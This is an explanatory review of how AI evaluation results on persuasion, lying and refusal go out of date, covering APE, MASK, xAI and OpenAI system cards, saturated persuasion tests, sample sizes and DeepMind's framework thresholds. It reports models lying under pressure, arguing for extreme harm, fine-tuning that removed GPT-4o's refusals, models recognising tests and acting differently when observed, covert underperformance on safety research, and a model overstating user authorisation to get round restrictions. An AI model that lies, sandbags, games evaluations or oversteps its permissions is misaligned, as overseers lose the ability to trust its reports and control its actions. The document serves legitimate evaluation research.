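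So the difference between AI and human persuaders matters most when people act soon after the conversation, for instance by donating or voting that week. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but the researchers didn't test this.

The November revision also has a more cautious conclusion. In June, the team wrote that its findings "establish frontier AI as a more capable conversational persuader" than the experts. In November, it wrote that frontier AI "was a more capable persuader in text-based conversation" than the experts it tested. The past tense ties the claim to the models of that time.

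### A near-tie in formal debate

One month before the first version of that paper, another team that included Hackenburg published a quite different result in *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). The study entered Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, in 100 Oxford-style debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Five people rated each debate without knowing who the debaters were. The model won 51.2 per cent of the time and came sixth of the 21 debaters on average score.

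That win rate is close to 50%. With 500 ratings, chance alone could move it by about 4 points either way, and by more if the five raters of a debate tended to agree. The raters generally scored the model higher than the humans for clarity and confidence, but not for how convincing it was or how well it used evidence.

Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, about 22 months before the paper appeared, although the abstract calls the model state-of-the-art. The model's age could explain the tie, but the task was also different. In a formal debate, an expert can answer the model's claims in front of the same audience, and raters judge who argued better. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI spoke to each listener without an opponent, and the researchers measured how far the listener's opinion moved. Entering Claude Opus 4.6 in the same debates would show how much of the difference comes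 from the model.

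## Why results on lying and refusal can reverse between releases

How often a model lies or refuses depends mainly on how its developer trained it, and the developer can change that training with every release.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes how one company does this. xAI trains the model on examples of reasoning about its refusal policy, then on a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, to improve the model's judgement of where to draw the line. A second model grades answers for undesirable behaviour such as lying, and bad grades lower the reward that the training gives. If xAI changes the policy, the examples or the size of the penalty, the next Grok may lie or refuse more often or less often than the last, whether or not it is any more capable.

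In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a little further training on harmful requests and answers, using a service that OpenAI offers to customers. The original model had refused between 9 and 39 per cent of requests to argue for extreme harm, depending on the subject. The retrained model refused at most 2 per cent. The team reports that it was about as persuasive as the original, so the training changed the model's propensity to argue for harm without changing its capability to persuade.

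Developers nearly always want more capability, so a forecaster has some reason to expect next year's model to score higher than this year's. Refusal rates can move either way, because companies want fewer harmful answers but also fewer needless refusals. Companies may also not measure a particular behaviour until someone outside complains.

### What the Attempt-to-Persuade evaluation asks

The GPT-4o experiment was part of the Attempt-to-Persuade Eval (APE), a larger project by the research group FAR.AI and several universities. APE tests whether a model will try to persuade someone, regardless of whether it succeeds. Researchers can therefore cover subjects that they could not ethically test on people, such as terrorist recruitment.

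The tested model is told to persuade a user of a statement. A second model plays the user, whose initial belief in the statement is between 0 and 20 out of 100. A third model judges whether each message from the tested model tries to persuade, and a fourth checks for outright refusals. Some replies neither refuse nor argue for the statement. One model, told to argue for a crime against children, argued instead that people should study such crimes to prevent them.

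APE uses 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories. The categories are harmless facts, harmless opinions ("Cake is better than pie"), controversial issues, conspiracy theories, statements that would weaken human control of AI, and extreme topics, which cover physical violence, torture, human trafficking, mass murder and child sexual abuse. The figure most often quoted from APE is the share of extreme topics on which a model attempts persuasion in its first reply.

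The scoring is good enough to show large differences between models, but a difference of ten points may mean very little. Three researchers labelled a sample of messages by hand, with hard cases added, and the automatic marking matched their majority verdict 84 per cent of the time. When five models marked the same GPT-4o conversations, the attempt rate on extreme topics ranged from 56 to 65 per cent. With a different model playing the user, the range was 57 to 74 per cent. The paper's results for GPT-4o in different experiments were 59, 64 and about 69 per cent.

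### Results in August 2025 and February 2026

In the 2025 results, every model argued for the harmless statements. On the extreme topics, GPT-4o attempted persuasion most of the time and Claude Opus 4 did in about 30 per cent of cases. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 almost always declined. Anthropic released Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 together, so model age can't explain the gap between them.

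GPT-4o also refused all 100 requests when the researchers asked for direct help with the same extreme acts. In announcing the results of *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) suggest that tests of refusal had largely overlooked incitement and radicalisation. They tested the March, May and June 2025 versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and told Google that the May version attempted persuasion on extreme topics at a very high rate. The June version's rate was about 50 percentage points lower on two of the five extreme topics, which makes their explanation seem likely. All three versions had the same name, apart from a "preview" label on the first two.

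Based on that trend, one would have expected Google's next model to do better still. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) repeated the test on newer models from the same three companies.

| Developer | 2025 model | Attempts on extreme topics | Retested model | Attempts on extreme topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 59–69% | GPT-5.1 | Near zero |
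| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | About 30% | Claude Opus 4.5 | Near zero |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% | Gemini 3 Pro | About 90% (low reasoning), about 25% (high reasoning) |

GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 also refused 15 to 20 per cent of the time on conspiracy theories and on undermining human control, topics that earlier models had hardly ever refused. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost everything. Only two of the twelve models in the 2025 paper, both small and old, had been more compliant than Gemini 3 Pro on the extreme topics.

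The team's main finding was that GPT and Claude had improved and Gemini had worsened. But Gemini worsened only at the low reasoning setting. At the high setting, Gemini 3 Pro's rate of about 25 per cent is below the 35 per cent reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a tester who used that setting would have reported a small improvement or no change. Reasoning made no difference to the other two models. The wording of the instruction mattered less. The rate was still 75 per cent after the team removed a sentence that called the exercise a research study and another that urged the model to persuade as if its life depended on it.

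Results for other models in the family don't show how a new model will behave either. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small model, attempted persuasion on nearly all the extreme topics, and in that generation the Flash models were less safe than the larger Pro models. In the next generation, Gemini 3 Flash attempted persuasion less often than Gemini 3 Pro.

Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro also found a greater propensity to manipulate, but no significant increase in how well the manipulation worked. Kowal and colleagues object that the estimates of success were too imprecise to rule out a large increase, and that some of them had roughly doubled.

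Later runs of APE have mostly confirmed old results. In March 2026, Inspect Evals' *APE*, part of a public collection of tests, repeated the first round with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, all from spring 2025. The attempt rates on extreme topics were 10, 3 and 0 per cent, close to the original rates. So a refusal rate can stay accurate for a dated version that the developer doesn't change, even when it doesn't predict the rate for the next one. In a smaller project the same year, Begmuratov's *Reproducing FAR.AI's study on LLMs* found that four open-weight models, which anyone can download, argued for conspiracy theories in 85 to 100 per cent of cases.

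The three models in the February retest have since been superseded too, and we can infer little from their figures about GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Updating the figures would be cheap. The March run needed no human participants, so it took only about 20 minutes per model and cost about \$16 for all three.

### Telling a lie from a mistake

Refusal is fairly easy to recognise, but lying isn't, because a model that says something false may simply be wrong. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, get round this by finding out first what the model believes. They ask it a factual question in a neutral way several times and check that the answers agree. Separately, they put the model in a situation that rewards a false answer, such as writing a press statement for an organisation with something to hide. If $B$ is the model's belief, $S$ its statement under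 pressure and $T$ the truth, then

$$\text{lie: } S \neq B \qquad\qquad \text{error: } B \neq T$$

A model that writes that the poverty rate was under 5 per cent has lied if it believes the rate was 11 per cent, but has only made a mistake if it believes what it wrote. By this measure, Grok 2 lied in 63.0 per cent of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 per cent.

Ren and colleagues then compared 27 models and found that those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). *Smarter models lie less*, a later forum post, reports the opposite from more recent MASK scores. Honesty correlated positively with three tests of general ability, at 0.15, 0.47 and 0.52, though the lowest correlation could be due to chance.

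These findings can both be true, since one uses computing power, the other uses test scores, and the models are different. But a forecast that treated the first correlation as a law would have been bad. Even the highest of the later correlations accounts for only about a quarter of the variation ($0.52^2 \approx 0.27$), and Gemini 2.5 Pro lied far more than models of similar ability.

Scale Labs' public ranking, *MASK*, tests several generations of models on the same 500 unpublished questions. The table gives lie rates for pairs of models from the same developer.

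| Earlier model | Lie rate | Later model | Lie rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 21.0% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 27.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 17.9% | Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | 4.7% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 39.9% | GPT-4.5 | 43.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 51.3% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 38.6% | Llama 4 Maverick | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 42.7% | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 47.0% |

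The later model lied more in four pairs of releases and less in two. The changes for GPT and DeepSeek are within the margin of error, but the others are not. Claude's lying rate rose in one pair and fell in another.

Falls in lying rates, in particular, may not mean that newer models are more honest. The question writers tested drafts on models from 2024, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, and aimed for questions that made those models lie. A newer model may resist these questions and still lie in response to ones written with it in mind. Evading a question also counts as not lying. In the original study no model was openly honest in more than 46 per cent of cases, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which lied in 26.6 per cent, must have evaded or shown no settled belief in at least 27 per cent.

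Lie rates from different publications also aren't safe to compare. Ren and colleagues reported a lie rate of 28.0 per cent for Llama 3.1 405B, more than ten points below its rate in the ranking. The model was the same, so differences in the questions or procedure must account for most of the gap.

### Changes in one family of models

xAI has published results for more successive models than most companies. The table combines the Grok 4.20 card with xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). For the lie rate, xAI used a modified version of MASK with Grok 4.20.

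| Measure | Grok 4 (2025) | Grok 4.1 (November 2025) | Grok 4.20 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lied under pressure (MASK) | 43% | 49% | 27% |
| Gave in to a user's wrong suggestion | 7% | 19% | 4% |
| Endorsed a user's delusions | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| Correct answers on hacking knowledge | 79% | 84% | 91% |

The three rates of bad behaviour rose and then fell below their starting levels, while the knowledge score rose each time. Another capability score, Grok's win rate in a game where it has to trick another model into saying a codeword, went from 13 to 0 to 8 per cent.

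The Grok 4.1 card credits honesty training with reducing lies, although the lying rate it reports is higher than Grok 4's. Both could be true if Grok 4.1 lied even more before that training. Better instruction-following can also make a model easier to misuse. When an operator's instructions encouraged misuse, the three models complied in 16, 20 and 32 per cent of tests, and xAI attributes the latest rise to improved instruction-following.

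Models released close together can differ even more. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical forum post, reports that Grok Code Fast 1, a 2025 coding model, lied in 71.9 per cent of cases on MASK. xAI had just set itself a limit of 50 per cent, and it defended the release partly by arguing that few people would use the model as a general assistant.

For Grok 4.5, xAI stopped counting answers in which the model was obviously playing a role. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* reports a lie rate of 0.67 per cent, down from 27 per cent, but nobody can tell from the published figures how much of the drop comes from the new scoring. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* uses the new scoring for both Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, so those two models can be compared. The rate rose from 0.67 per cent of questions to 1.90 per cent.

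One kind of dishonesty can also increase while another decreases in the same release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that the model lied under pressure more than recent Claude models, mostly when instructed to make false claims that it judged fairly harmless. But it was less likely than earlier models to say it had finished a task when it hadn't. On Anthropic's overall measure of bad behaviour, it was slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. Three months earlier, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* had described the previous model's overall level of bad behaviour, including deception, as low and similar to Claude Opus 4.8's. A reader who saw only these overall results would miss the decline in honesty under pressure.

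OpenAI's recent releases provide a similar pair of results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the public product's safeguards, went beyond its authorised target in 48 per cent of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, from November 2026, reports that Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, whereas its predecessor showed essentially no such gap.

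### Skill at deception

How well a model deceives is a matter of capability, and the older evidence suggests that more capable models do it better. The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a version of GPT-3 failed even simple tests that required it to mislead someone, while GPT-4 passed them. In Hoodwinked, a game with a hidden killer, GPT-4 avoided being caught as the killer more often than smaller models did. In the similar game Werewolf, a system built around GPT-4 won as often as humans in the deceptive role. Researchers don't know whether size, data or training method made the difference.

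*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, 2026) simulated 35 games of Mafia, another social deduction game, with GPT-4o as the players. GPT-4 Turbo then read the transcripts and guessed who the mafia were, and it was right less often than with games between humans. This may mean that GPT-4o hides its role better than people do. It could also mean that players who all write in GPT-4o's style are hard to tell apart, or that GPT-4 Turbo is bad at identifying the mafia. GPT-4o was about 20 months old when the study appeared.

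In all these games, the deceivers' win rate depends partly on how good their opponents are. If researchers have copies of a new model play each other, both its deceivers and its detectives may be better than the old model's, so the deceivers' win rate might not change. *WOLF* (2025), a benchmark based on Werewolf, addresses this by recording both whether each statement was deceptive and whether the other players thought it was.

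Some papers confuse how well models lie with how often they lie. *WOLF* cites MASK as finding that larger models conceal their lies more effectively, but MASK's lie rate measures how often a model contradicts its own beliefs, regardless of whether it deceives anyone. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) stays closer to the evidence when it links capability to skill at deception. It cites the BeHonest benchmark, in which larger models often lied strategically to win at Werewolf.

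More capable models have generally been better at lying when a game or an instruction called for it, but whether they lie more often has varied with the developer and the release. The games mostly used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the link between capability and skill at lying is untested on the models of late 2026, though a reversal would be surprising.

### When the model recognises the test

A behavioural result can be unreliable on the day it appears if the model could tell that it was being tested. Suppose a model lies in a share $p$ of real situations, recognises a share $r$ of the test questions as a test, and never lies when it does. The test will then give

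$$\text{measured lie rate} = (1 - r)\,p$$

In a hypothetical example, a model that lies 20 per cent of the time and never recognises that it is being tested scores 20 per cent. A successor that lies just as often in ordinary use, but recognises nine tests in ten and answers those honestly, scores 2 per cent. The developer would appear to have almost eliminated lying, but users would notice no difference.

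Researchers can't observe $r$ directly, so they usually look for remarks about being tested in the model's written reasoning. xAI found such remarks in 10, 8 and 9 per cent of its audit scenarios for Grok 4, 4.1 and 4.20. If the models recognised the test only in those scenarios, recognition would reduce a lie rate of 20 per cent only to about 18 per cent. But xAI acknowledges that a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

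GPT-6 Astra makes that gap more worrying. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that Astra mentioned being tested much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it writes down less of its reasoning, so it may recognise tests more often than it mentions them. Apollo Research, an independent tester with early access, concluded that this made its own tests of the model somewhat useless. OpenAI's figure of 0 per cent for exceeding the authorised target is also weaker evidence than it would be from a model that rarely recognises tests, although nobody has shown that Astra recognised that particular test, and the improvement may be entirely real.

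Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. A model that takes a scenario for fiction may say false things it would never tell a real customer, so xAI no longer counts obvious role-play as lying. The standard APE instruction includes a sentence informing the tested model that it is taking part in a research study. Gemini 3 Pro complied less often without that sentence, but the team removed another sentence at the same time, so the study label may not have contributed to the change.

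Test designers try to make their scenarios harder to recognise as tests. Ren and colleagues used questions written by people, partly because models often use invented names such as "ABC Company", which can reveal that a scenario is a test. Such precautions can also go out of date, since a model from late 2026 may recognise a test that a model in 2025 did not.

Developers can also monitor real use. Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 while its own staff worked with the model, and found rare cases of it getting round restrictions, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Together with similar problems, these cases made up less than 0.01 per cent of the monitored outputs. Monitoring catches only what the monitors recognise as wrong, and it can't begin until people are using the model. Outside researchers seldom have access to such records, so most published results on lying and refusal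 aren't checked against real use.

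## When a test can no longer tell models apart

A test can also stop being useful even when models behave during it as they do in ordinary use. Once a test is saturated, nearly all models get the same score, and a new model's result shows only that it is no worse than the others. One of the four persuasion tests that OpenAI ran in 2024 and early 2025 clearly reached this point.

### OpenAI's persuasion tests

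The ChangeMyView evaluation is named after a Reddit forum with 4 million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that change their minds. OpenAI collected posts and persuasive human replies, and had its models write their own replies. Human evaluators, who were not the original posters, graded each reply from 1 to 5. The score is the probability, in percent, that a random model reply gets a higher grade than a random human one. A score of 50 means the model does as well as the Reddit writers, and OpenAI set the threshold for "clear superhuman performance" at 95.

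In MakeMePay, the tested model plays a con artist and GPT-4o plays a person who has just received \$100. OpenAI ran 1,000 conversations for each model and recorded how often GPT-4o paid and how much of the money it gave away.

In MakeMeSay, the tested model gets a codeword, such as "crate", and has to make GPT-4o say it. The model wins only if GPT-4o says the word first and then can't guess the codeword. In the fourth test, people compared short political messages by different models.

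OpenAI published the scores in system cards, the reports that accompany its releases. The *o1 System Card* from September 2024 covers the early versions o1-preview and o1-mini, and the *o1 System Card* from December 2024 covers the finished o1. The *o3-mini System Card*, *Deep research System Card* and *GPT-4.5 System Card* followed in January and February 2025. Where the table gives two figures, the first is for a version without safety measures such as training to refuse harmful requests, and the second is for the version with them.

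| Model | Card | ChangeMyView (percentile) | MakeMePay (% of conversations with a payment) | MakeMeSay (% won) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | September 2024 | 50.2 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | September 2024 | 78.1 | 1.1 | 26.2 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 68.4 / 69.5 | 14.8 / 0.7 | 48.1 / 38.9 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 75.7 / 81.8 | 25.8 / 11.6 | 49.8 / 49.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 80–90 | 24 / 27 | About 20 points above GPT-4o |
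| o3-mini | January 2025 | 80–90 | 79 / lower | 73 (without safety measures) |
| Deep research | February 2025 | 80–90 | 36 | 24 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | – | 57 | 72 |

The ChangeMyView test saturated. In September 2024, the newer models ranged from the 68th to the 82nd percentile. From December, OpenAI placed every model it tested, including GPT-4o, between the 80th and 90th. The scores weren't stable enough for the remaining differences to mean much. OpenAI's September system card puts GPT-3.5 at the 50th percentile, but Ars Technica's *OpenAI: Our models are more persuasive than 82% of Reddit users* puts it at the 38th. That 12-point discrepancy is wider than the 10-point range containing all the scores from December onward.

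On MakeMePay, the highest payment rate rose from 26 to 79 per cent in less than five months, which left little room for the next model to score higher. But o3-mini, which had the highest rate, collected only 9 per cent of the money, or about \$11 per payment. Deep research collected the largest share, at 21 per cent. GPT-4.5 received payments more often than deep research but less money in total, because it often asked for just \$2 or \$3. Ranking models by money instead of payments would have kept the test useful for longer and changed their order.

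Models could still score higher on MakeMeSay, but their scores didn't follow general ability very well. OpenAI noted that more intelligent models seemed to win more often, but deep research, which beat o3-mini on several of OpenAI's biology tests, won less often than GPT-4o.

In February 2025, OpenAI announced that it was reconsidering its approach to persuasion, citing gaps in its tests rather than saturation. It wrote that real influence also depends on how people personalise and distribute content and on repeated exposure, none of which its tests measured.

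### How tests lose their power to separate models

The simplest cause is a score that can't go any further. In Kowal and colleagues' retest, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 were already near zero on APE's extreme topics, so their successors can't visibly improve. Even a score of zero leaves some doubt, because APE has only 100 extreme statements. A model that attempts persuasion 3 per cent of the time has a chance of

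$$0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$$

of getting through all of them without a single attempt.

With enough trials, scores near the limit can still be informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports resistance to prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page or document to trick a model. The success rate for resisting them rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent, so the failure rate fell from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent, an eighteenfold reduction. OpenAI dropped two older prompt-injection tests because recent models had saturated them.

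A test can also stop telling models apart once they beat the people it compares them with. ChangeMyView compares models with people who reply on a forum, so once a model usually wins, the test can't measure how much better it has become. The grading scale may make this worse. Suppose each reply gets a single grade, and one human reply in ten gets the top grade of 5. A model that always got a 5 would beat nine-tenths of the human replies and tie with the rest. It would score 90, or 95 if a tie counts as half a win, so it could never pass OpenAI's superhuman mark however persuasive it was.

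A test can also fail because its judge is weaker than the models it scores. Inspect Evals' version of APE uses GPT-4o by default to play the user and to score persuasion attempts, and the smaller GPT-4o mini to recognise refusals. GPT-4o can probably recognise an open argument for a conspiracy theory, but it is more likely to miss manipulation that a stronger model has disguised as neutral advice. The score would then fall as models became subtler, and testers might mistake that for better behaviour.

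Testers who keep their transcripts can have a newer judge mark them again. Re-marking doesn't fix an outdated simulated user, because its replies shaped the rest of the conversation. The new judge's marks also need to be checked against people's judgements. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) examines how models' judgements of persuasion diverge from those of humans. In it, a model reads a forum post and a reply, then predicts whether the poster gave the reply a delta, which marks a reply that changed their view. This is a good check because the prediction can be compared with the poster's own decision.

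Finally, models may have seen the test items in training. The ChangeMyView posts came from a public forum, and Kowatek's *OpenAI used this subreddit to test AI persuasion* describes such forums as a goldmine for companies that want human writing to train on. A model that has read a post and the reply that won the delta could reuse the winning argument. This would raise its score without making it more persuasive on a new subject.

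In the deep research card, OpenAI treats published benchmarks as contaminated and compares scores on some of them with and without web browsing. That comparison can show whether a model looked up the answers, but not whether it learned them in training. Nobody seems to have shown that contamination inflated the ChangeMyView scores. Testing a model only on posts written after its training data was collected would be a straightforward way to find out.

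### Whether anyone still runs the tests

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a ChangeMyView, MakeMePay or MakeMeSay score in 2026. The deep research card is the last of the five with a ChangeMyView result, and the GPT-4.5 card is the last with MakeMePay and MakeMeSay results. By the time OpenAI (2025) released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, it no longer tracked persuasion as a category of risk.

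The games are still in use elsewhere. The harmful manipulation section of xAI's April 2026 card for Grok 4.20 includes a codeword game similar to MakeMeSay, and Grok 4.20 won it 8 per cent of the time. Inspect Evals' *Make Me Pay* is a version of the payment game that anyone can run on any model.

TakeOverBench's *Persuasion & manipulation* is a public ranking based on MakeMeSay. Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 share first place with 60 per cent, and by spring 2026 the ranking had gone 13 months without an update. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, scores 25 per cent, almost the same as GPT-4o in OpenAI's own test and three times as much as Grok 4.20 in xAI's. The versions of the test probably differ too much for their scores to be comparable, though Grok may instead be unusually bad at the game.

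### Why experiments with people are different

An experiment that measures attitude change has no perfect score. The average effects in the large political experiments were mostly between 8 and 20 percentage points, and no model came close to moving everyone to the end of the scale. However, a person who already rates a statement 85 out of 100 can move up by only 15 points.

Suppose half the participants start at 85 on a 100-point scale and half start at 35. An argument strong enough to move people by 20 points moves the first half by 15 and the second by 20, for an average of 17.5. One strong enough to move people by 30 points moves the first half by 15 and the second by 30, for an average of 22.5. The second argument is 10 points stronger, but the experiment shows a difference of only 5.

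Researchers can avoid this by having the model argue against whatever each participant believes. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) did so in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, which left every participant's rating room to move at least 50 points. Participants gave a new rating after every message from GPT-5. They fell into two groups of similar size. One moved by about 4 points on average, and the other moved by about 44, mostly early in the conversation, before drifting part of the way back. About half the participants therefore hardly moved despite having room to, and if a better model only moved the other half a little further, the average would rise slowly.

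Several models may get similar results with human participants because people have reached the limit of how far a conversation can move them, as the human-limits view predicts, or because the experiment is too small to detect a real difference. Including a model known to be weaker helps distinguish these explanations. If the experiment can't separate that model from the best ones, its failure to separate the best ones from each other means very little.

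### The sample needed to detect one percentage point

The number of participants needed to detect a difference of one percentage point between two models depends on how much people vary in their response to the same model. We assume that their changes in rating have a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale. This is close to the standard deviation of about 19 implied by the margin of error in the 2026 experiment that limited the AI to human speed and length, if each group had the planned 1,000 conversations.

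The usual formula for the number of people who must talk with each model is

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2 (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\delta$ the difference to be detected. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting one that does. With $\sigma = 20$ and $\delta = 1$,

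$$n = 2 \times 400 \times 7.84 = 6{,}272$$

so the two models together need 12,544 participants. They don't need a control group, because any drift in people's answers would affect both models equally. At nine minutes a conversation, that is nearly 1,900 hours of talking to answer one question about two models.

The table gives the number of participants per model for other assumptions.

| Difference to detect | Standard deviation 15 | Standard deviation 20 | Standard deviation 30 |
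|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,528 | 6,272 | 14,112 |
| 2 points | 882 | 1,568 | 3,528 |
| 3 points | 392 | 697 | 1,568 |
| 5 points | 141 | 251 | 564 |

Even *The Levers of Political Persuasion* had only about 4,000 participants for each of its 19 models, enough to detect a difference of about 1.25 points between two models. The researchers also had to divide participants between strategies and other conditions, so most of their model comparisons were less precise. Ranking 19 models to within one point would take about 119,000 people.

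Experiments need more people when the outcome is a yes or a no, as in Chen and colleagues' main measure. Each person then counts as either 0 or 100, and the standard deviation can be as high as 50. Detecting a one-point difference between models could take 39,200 people per model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 led Grok 4 by 6.9 points, a difference that takes only about 820 people per model to detect. Experiments of the present size can therefore distinguish the best model from the worst, but probably not a new release from a slightly older one.

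### What the proposed remedies cost

When a model outperforms the people it is compared with, one remedy is to recruit stronger people. This makes the comparison more meaningful but lengthens the delay. The fieldwork for the 2026 experiments with champion debaters took almost seven months, and the AI still won at its normal speed. There may be no stronger group left to recruit for a text conversation, so this comparison is close to saturation too.

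Measuring real behaviour, such as donations or signatures, makes a result more valid. Noels and colleagues distinguish direct outcomes from proxies such as perceived effectiveness, and ChangeMyView's grades are proxies. Asking for a signature adds only a minute or two to each conversation. But if about half the participants sign, the standard deviation is close to 50, and the experiment needs about six times as many people as one that uses ratings with a standard deviation of 20. Recruiting the extra people takes longer, so measuring behaviour doesn't shorten the delay either.

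OpenAI acknowledged in the o3-mini card that using a model for weeks or months might have effects that its tests missed. Studying longer relationships would address this gap. An eight-week experiment can look for such effects, but it lasts longer than the typical model has recently stayed at the top of Epoch AI's scale. This remedy adds the most delay, so it makes more sense for questions about people, such as whether they come to trust a chatbot, than for ranking models.

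Tournaments between models are much faster. In *AREG*, Sakhawat and Sadab (2026) have every model negotiate over money with every other, and they measure how well each one persuades and resists persuasion. Such a tournament doesn't saturate in the usual way because the opponents improve too. For the same reason, the ranking can't show whether models overall have become more persuasive unless an anchor model stays in the tournament from one round to the next. Tournaments also measure influence over models, so the results would need checking against people before anyone could draw conclusions about voters or customers.

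OpenAI's test of political messages was another fast contest between models, but people judged it. They saw two messages, one of them by GPT-4o, and chose the more persuasive. The o1 model won 47.1 per cent of these comparisons in the December 2024 system card and 53.3 per cent in the January 2025 system card. Either of two changes could explain the reversal. The December figure was for a version of o1 without safety measures, and OpenAI had also been updating GPT-4o, which can change the score of any model compared with it.

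### Simulated participants

Simulated participants could shorten the delay most, because a tester can run thousands of conversations without recruiting anyone. But a model told to play a voter may not change its mind as a voter would. Kowal and colleagues cite such failures as one reason APE records only whether a model attempts persuasion. Researchers are trying to make the simulations more realistic, for example in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026).

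Moore and colleagues built a simulated person with an explicit set of beliefs. For the statement "Social media are making people stupid", one supporting belief might be that short videos reduce people's attention span. The program splits each incoming message into separate claims and identifies the beliefs each claim is relevant to. It then raises or lowers the probability of those beliefs, and a language model writes a reply consistent with the updated beliefs.

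GPT-5.4 rated how human the conversations and belief changes looked on a scale from 0 to 100, giving real participants 80.0, the new simulation 81.3 and an ordinary model playing a person 64.7. When the persuader took a naive approach, the ordinary model moved 7.6 points towards the persuader's side, while the new simulation moved 6.9 points away. The choice of simulation also affected which of several recent models appeared most persuasive. A developer who tested a new model only on the ordinary simulation might therefore overestimate how persuasive it was and rank it wrongly.

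The check has weaknesses. GPT-5.4 was the judge and a smaller version of it ran the simulation, so the judge may have been biased towards text like its own. The real participants had only talked with GPT-5, and people may respond differently to a later model. Moore and colleagues also ran a firmer test, comparing the simulation with how individual people changed their minds, but it covered 76 people and one statement.

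Repeating a check with real people for each new persuader would be much quicker than running a full experiment. Moore and colleagues' human data came from 255 conversations, compared with the 12,544 needed to detect a one-point difference between two models. But with a standard deviation of 20, an average from 255 people has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. A check of that size could reveal large errors in a simulation, but it couldn't establish that the simulation is accurate to within a point.

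## What safety frameworks and laws require when a result ages

A developer that releases a new version every few weeks can't run a large persuasion experiment each time, so it needs a rule to decide which versions to test again and when an older model's result will do. Some companies have written such rules into their safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. European and American laws add requirements, though few mention persuasion.

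### Google DeepMind's level for harmful manipulation

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). It published the current version, 3.1, on 17 April 2026 (Google DeepMind, 2026). According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this version is the only update that came without a press release.

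The framework sets "critical capability levels", points at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company takes precautions. A model reaches the level for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and if severe additional harm could reasonably follow. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) described the new category more loosely, as models persuasive enough to change users' beliefs. Nearly every model in the large political experiments would meet that description, so the real threshold must be much higher, but it is unclear how much higher because the framework doesn't put a number on "substantially". DeepMind calls the level exploratory and says it may change a good deal.

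The level covers people misusing a model to manipulate others. A separate level for "stealth and situational awareness" covers deception by the model itself. It concerns whether a model could recognise its circumstances and evade basic oversight.

DeepMind deals with ageing results mainly through alert thresholds, which it sets slightly below the critical levels. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) explains the reasoning. If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next regular test will reach the critical level. Let $A$ be the alert threshold, $C$ the critical level, $g$ the fastest plausible rate of progress and $t$ the time until the next test. The assumption is safe if

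$$g\,t < C - A$$

In an invented example with an alert threshold of 80, a critical level of 100 and progress of 5 points a month, a test result can be relied on for up to four months, or two if progress doubles. Under the framework, DeepMind may test more often or move the threshold when progress speeds up. But the framework doesn't give the interval between tests or express the manipulation threshold as a number, so outsiders can't check whether the gap between the threshold and the critical level is wide enough.

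### Which versions get a full assessment

DeepMind runs a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. Under its framework, a later version needs another full assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and DeepMind also believes the improvement could seriously weaken its case that the model's risks are acceptable.

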